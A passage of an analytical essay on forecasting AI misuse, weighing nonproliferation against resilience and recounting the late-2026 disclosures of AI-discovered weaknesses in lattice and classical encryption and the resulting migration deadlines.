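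Suppose the forecaster starts with a 5% probability that attackers have the capability, and thinks there is a 70% chance of seeing no legitimate demonstration if they don't. In fields where legitimate actors almost always lead, there might be only a 10% chance of no demonstration if attackers already have the capability. Then

P(A | N) = 0.10 × 0.05 / (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.70 × 0.95) ≈ 0.7%

In fields where the order is weak, that chance might be 60%:

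P(A | N) = 0.60 × 0.05 / (0.60 × 0.05 + 0.70 × 0.95) ≈ 4.3%

If legitimate actors reliably reach a capability first, the absence of a legitimate demonstration reduces the probability that attackers have it to about a seventh of what it was. When the order is weak, the probability barely changes. No lawful user wanted TATP, for example, so a later legitimate demonstration would be unlikely whether or not attackers had the explosive, and the probability would stay close to 5%.

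Secrecy weakens the inference even when legitimate actors usually reach a capability first. Suppose they hide half of their demonstrations. The chance of seeing none rises from 10% to 55% if attackers have the capability, and from 70% to 85% if they don't. After seeing none, the forecaster's estimate that attackers have the capability is then 3.3% instead of 0.7%. Most of the reassurance depended on assuming that legitimate actors would disclose their demonstrations.

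Small probabilities also add up when a forecaster is watching many capabilities. If there is a 0.7% chance that attackers already have any given capability that no legitimate actor has demonstrated, and the capabilities are independent, there is about an even chance that attackers have at least one out of 100. At 4.3% each, it's almost certain.

### Slow the spread, use the gap, or prepare anyway

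Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made a case for nonproliferation in 2025. As Toner summarizes it, there are enough terrorists that it is safe to assume some will attempt attacks, nobody can reliably stop every attempt, and one success could kill thousands or millions of people. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want governments and companies to track advanced chips, guard the weights of dangerous models and build in safeguards against misuse.

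The case is strongest for threats with no good defence. If a vaccine against an engineered virus would take ten years, no plausible warning is long enough, and L is the only term in the equation that anyone can usefully change. On this view, spare time is negative unless governments keep extending the lag. Controls that look excessive for ordinary crime might be justified if they prevent even one such attack.

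Toner's main objection is that a policy against misuse has to restrict a fixed level of capability, which takes less computing power to reach every year. She asks readers to imagine that nuclear weapons needed less and less uranium, until anyone with a large enough plot of land fell under suspicion because soil contains traces of it. Chip tracking could run into the same problem. If training a model with a given capability takes 100,000 chips now and the number falls 10-fold a year, it will take only eight chips in about four years, and inspectors would have to search basements. Toner thinks controls on chips make more sense when the aim is to limit who can train the best models, because those still need enormous clusters.

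She would rather use the adaptation buffer to prepare for a capability that will spread anyway. For cyber security, her examples include helping operators of power grids and other critical infrastructure rework their defences, building defensive tools with the best available models, and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack. For biology, she suggests better screening of DNA orders, vaccines that work against many viruses, stockpiles of protective equipment and earlier detection of outbreaks. She isn't a specialist in either field and offers these as rough ideas.

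According to Toner, developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying wide access, which increases L, and researchers can lengthen it by forecasting dangerous capabilities sooner, which reduces V. Her policy assumes that spare time is positive or that people can make it so. That assumption could fail suddenly if someone found a technique that made existing open-weight models much better at hacking, because attackers could use it on models they had already downloaded. She also doubts that society would cope if several threats arrived within a few years of one another.

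Toner's view is sometimes closer to nonproliferation than it sounds. When she presses advocates of nonproliferation, many turn out to want a delay of a year or two before open release, protection against theft, and time for defenders to adapt. She supports delays of that kind, but she opposes an indefinite ban, which she thinks would be both invasive and ineffective.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put more weight on resilience in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that a request to an AI model for a persuasive email doesn't show whether the user is selling shoes or stealing passwords. They would put defences where the attack happens, such as in email filters and web browsers, which can block the fraud whoever wrote the message. They also argue that nonproliferation requires every capable developer to comply,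 and that depending on a few closely guarded models creates single points of failure.

Resilience doesn't depend on a warning. If a city stockpiles masks before anyone demonstrates a new virus, R is close to zero when the warning comes, and the masks are still useful if attackers come first and there is no warning. This makes resilience the best of the policies for capabilities that no lawful user wants. But somebody has to pay for defences against threats that may never appear, and general defences may not be good enough against a new threat. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to change society over decades, which would give institutions much more time than the open-weight gap suggests.

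The policies suit different values of R. A buffer of months is enough for patches. Measures that take years have to start before the warning, so they belong under resilience. Restricting access is easiest to justify for a threat with no adequate defence, during the few years when only a handful of organisations can build the model.

### Encryption: the published results

In late 2026, AI companies issued two warnings about encryption within three days. Much of the encryption that protects the internet, including the widely used RSA and elliptic-curve methods, depends on mathematical problems that seem too hard to solve. A large enough quantum computer could solve the problems behind both methods. Nobody has built one, but NIST, the US standards agency, has been publishing replacements, known as post-quantum cryptography, since 2024. Two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on lattices, which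 are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

On 30 November, Anthropic published results on lattice cryptography that one of its unreleased models had found. The most prominent was an attack that would run on a quantum computer in "quasi-polynomial" time, meaning its running time grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size, n, but much more slowly than an exponential. For example, when n doubles from 256 to 512, n^(log₂ n) grows from 2^64 to 2^81, while 2^n grows from 2^256 to 2^512. If an attack's running time grows like n^(log₂ n), making the problem larger adds much less security than cryptographers had thought.

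This didn't make the current standards breakable. Anthropic had shared the results on 16 November with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of outside experts. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the attack would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations even against the smallest versions of the two standards. That is vastly more than the best earlier attacks, which are already impractical. The standards also keep n fixed at 256 and gain security by adding components, so the improvement doesn't directly apply to the way they scale.

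The panel expected the attack to improve soon but couldn't say whether improvements would ever threaten the standards. It recommended continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, choosing the highest security level that each application can support, and designing systems so that engineers can quickly replace an algorithm that fails. It also asked AI developers to report which systems had resisted attack and how hard they had tried to break them. That would help forecasters, because the lack of a known attack is much better evidence of security when someone has seriously tried to find one. NIST (2026) also assessed the results and said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards.

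This was a nearly ideal warning. Experts could examine the mathematics, they had two weeks' notice before publication, and nobody could use the attack yet. The most urgent advice was to continue a change already under way.

### Encryption: the discoveries that nobody will describe

On 2 December, three US government bodies, including the NSA, said in a joint statement that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". They found no "immediate and widespread threat". In a separate notice that day, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Both descriptions could be true if the flaws are serious but very few people can exploit them.

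Many people confused these discoveries with the lattice results from two days earlier. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the new discovery was "valid" and "not in the same ballpark" as the published work (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He had learned of it through classified channels and didn't expect criminals to be able to exploit it.

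Anthropic (2026) then published a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December. Researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses "in recent months" while testing unreleased models, and had promptly reported them to the US government. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed, and they don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The statement doesn't say whether both companies found the same weaknesses. If they did, other capable laboratories could probably find them soon.

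The companies won't publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery, so outsiders can't calculate V. But Reuters reported that Anthropic paused its cryptography research in October and Google paused its own in November, both at the NSA's request (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking*). If Anthropic's pause was a response to these discoveries, the government knew about them at least a month before the public did.

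The response will take much longer than that. The table lists the deadlines for moving to post-quantum cryptography and the time from the warning on 2 December to the end of each deadline period.

| Who | Deadline | Time from the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI, their own systems | First half of 2027 | 7 months |
| Google's recommendation | 2029 | 3 years |
| UK, highest-priority systems | End of 2030 | 4 years |
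| US, high-value and high-impact systems | 2030 for encryption keys, 2031 for digital signatures | 4 to 5 years |
| US government agencies, all systems | 2035 | 9 years |

Governments and Google set their deadlines before the warning, mainly with quantum computers in mind. Britain left its date unchanged, but *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that NIST is preparing a faster timetable for retiring the old methods. Anthropic and OpenAI cut their timetables from several years to about seven months, which suggests that they consider the problem serious and that organisations with money and skilled engineers can move much faster than the official deadlines.

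If low-resource attackers could repeat the discoveries after four to seven months, the time open-weight models have taken to catch up on hacking tests, the two companies would finish just in time or slightly late, and almost everyone else would be years late. The lag may be longer, though, because breaking encryption with new mathematics is probably much harder than the tasks in those tests, and an attack may need more computing power than a gang has. If Whitehouse is right that criminals won't manage it, the lag would be long, at least for now. Hostile states are a more immediate concern than criminals.

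States don't need to break the encryption today to benefit later. The NSA says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read once they can, as Sabin (2026), in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*, reports. For information that must stay secret for a period P after someone sends it, the spare time is

S = L − V − R − P

where L now runs until an adversary can break the encryption. Suppose a government office changes its encryption at the end of 2030. A message that it sent the day before, and that must stay secret for ten years, is safe only if nobody who copied it can break the old method before the end of 2040. Changing the encryption afterwards doesn't protect the copy.

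Officials didn't say which algorithm was affected, so engineers had to guess. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, argues from the NSA's wording that 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect much of the web, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure. The advisory still allows larger curves and long RSA keys in some uses, but earlier NSA guidance specified the same choices, so the wording would look much the same without a new attack. The security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a source he considers reliable that one of the 256-bit curves was broken in the cryptographers' sense, which can include attacks that are still impractical. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves are affected.

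Hurst points out that engineers don't need to settle this, since the remedy is to move to post-quantum cryptography either way. The details still affect what to change first and what to use in the meantime. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), the NSA's guidance suggests that RSA with 3,072-bit keys may serve as a stopgap for systems that can't switch yet. An engineer who follows Prince's advice would have little confidence in that stopgap. Soghoian worries that people will rush the change out of fear and take important systems offline in the process.

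The officials had a reason to be vague, because naming a broken algorithm would show hostile states where to look. Secrecy can increase L, but it also increases R if defenders waste time on the wrong systems. This trade-off gets worse as hints accumulate. By early December, anyone looking for the flaw could read several experts' guesses, while defenders still had no confirmation.

The NSA is considering rules for future research, and has proposed that people who do sensitive AI code-breaking work hold security clearances, that it get a first look at significant findings, and that commercial users of AI be less able to search for weaknesses in encryption. Such rules might keep new attacks from spreading. But they would also make the public's warning depend on an intelligence agency that has kept flaws secret to spy, as it did with the Windows flaw behind EternalBlue. And they would bind only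 companies within reach of the US government. Anthropic and OpenAI noted in their statement that American laboratories "are not the only research labs", so if American labs stop looking for weaknesses, a hostile state could find the next one first.

Soghoian asks whether the NSA knew about these weaknesses before the AI companies found them. Only people with access to classified information can answer that. If the agency did know, the first demonstration came before 2026, perhaps years before, and the public has had even less of the lead than it seems.
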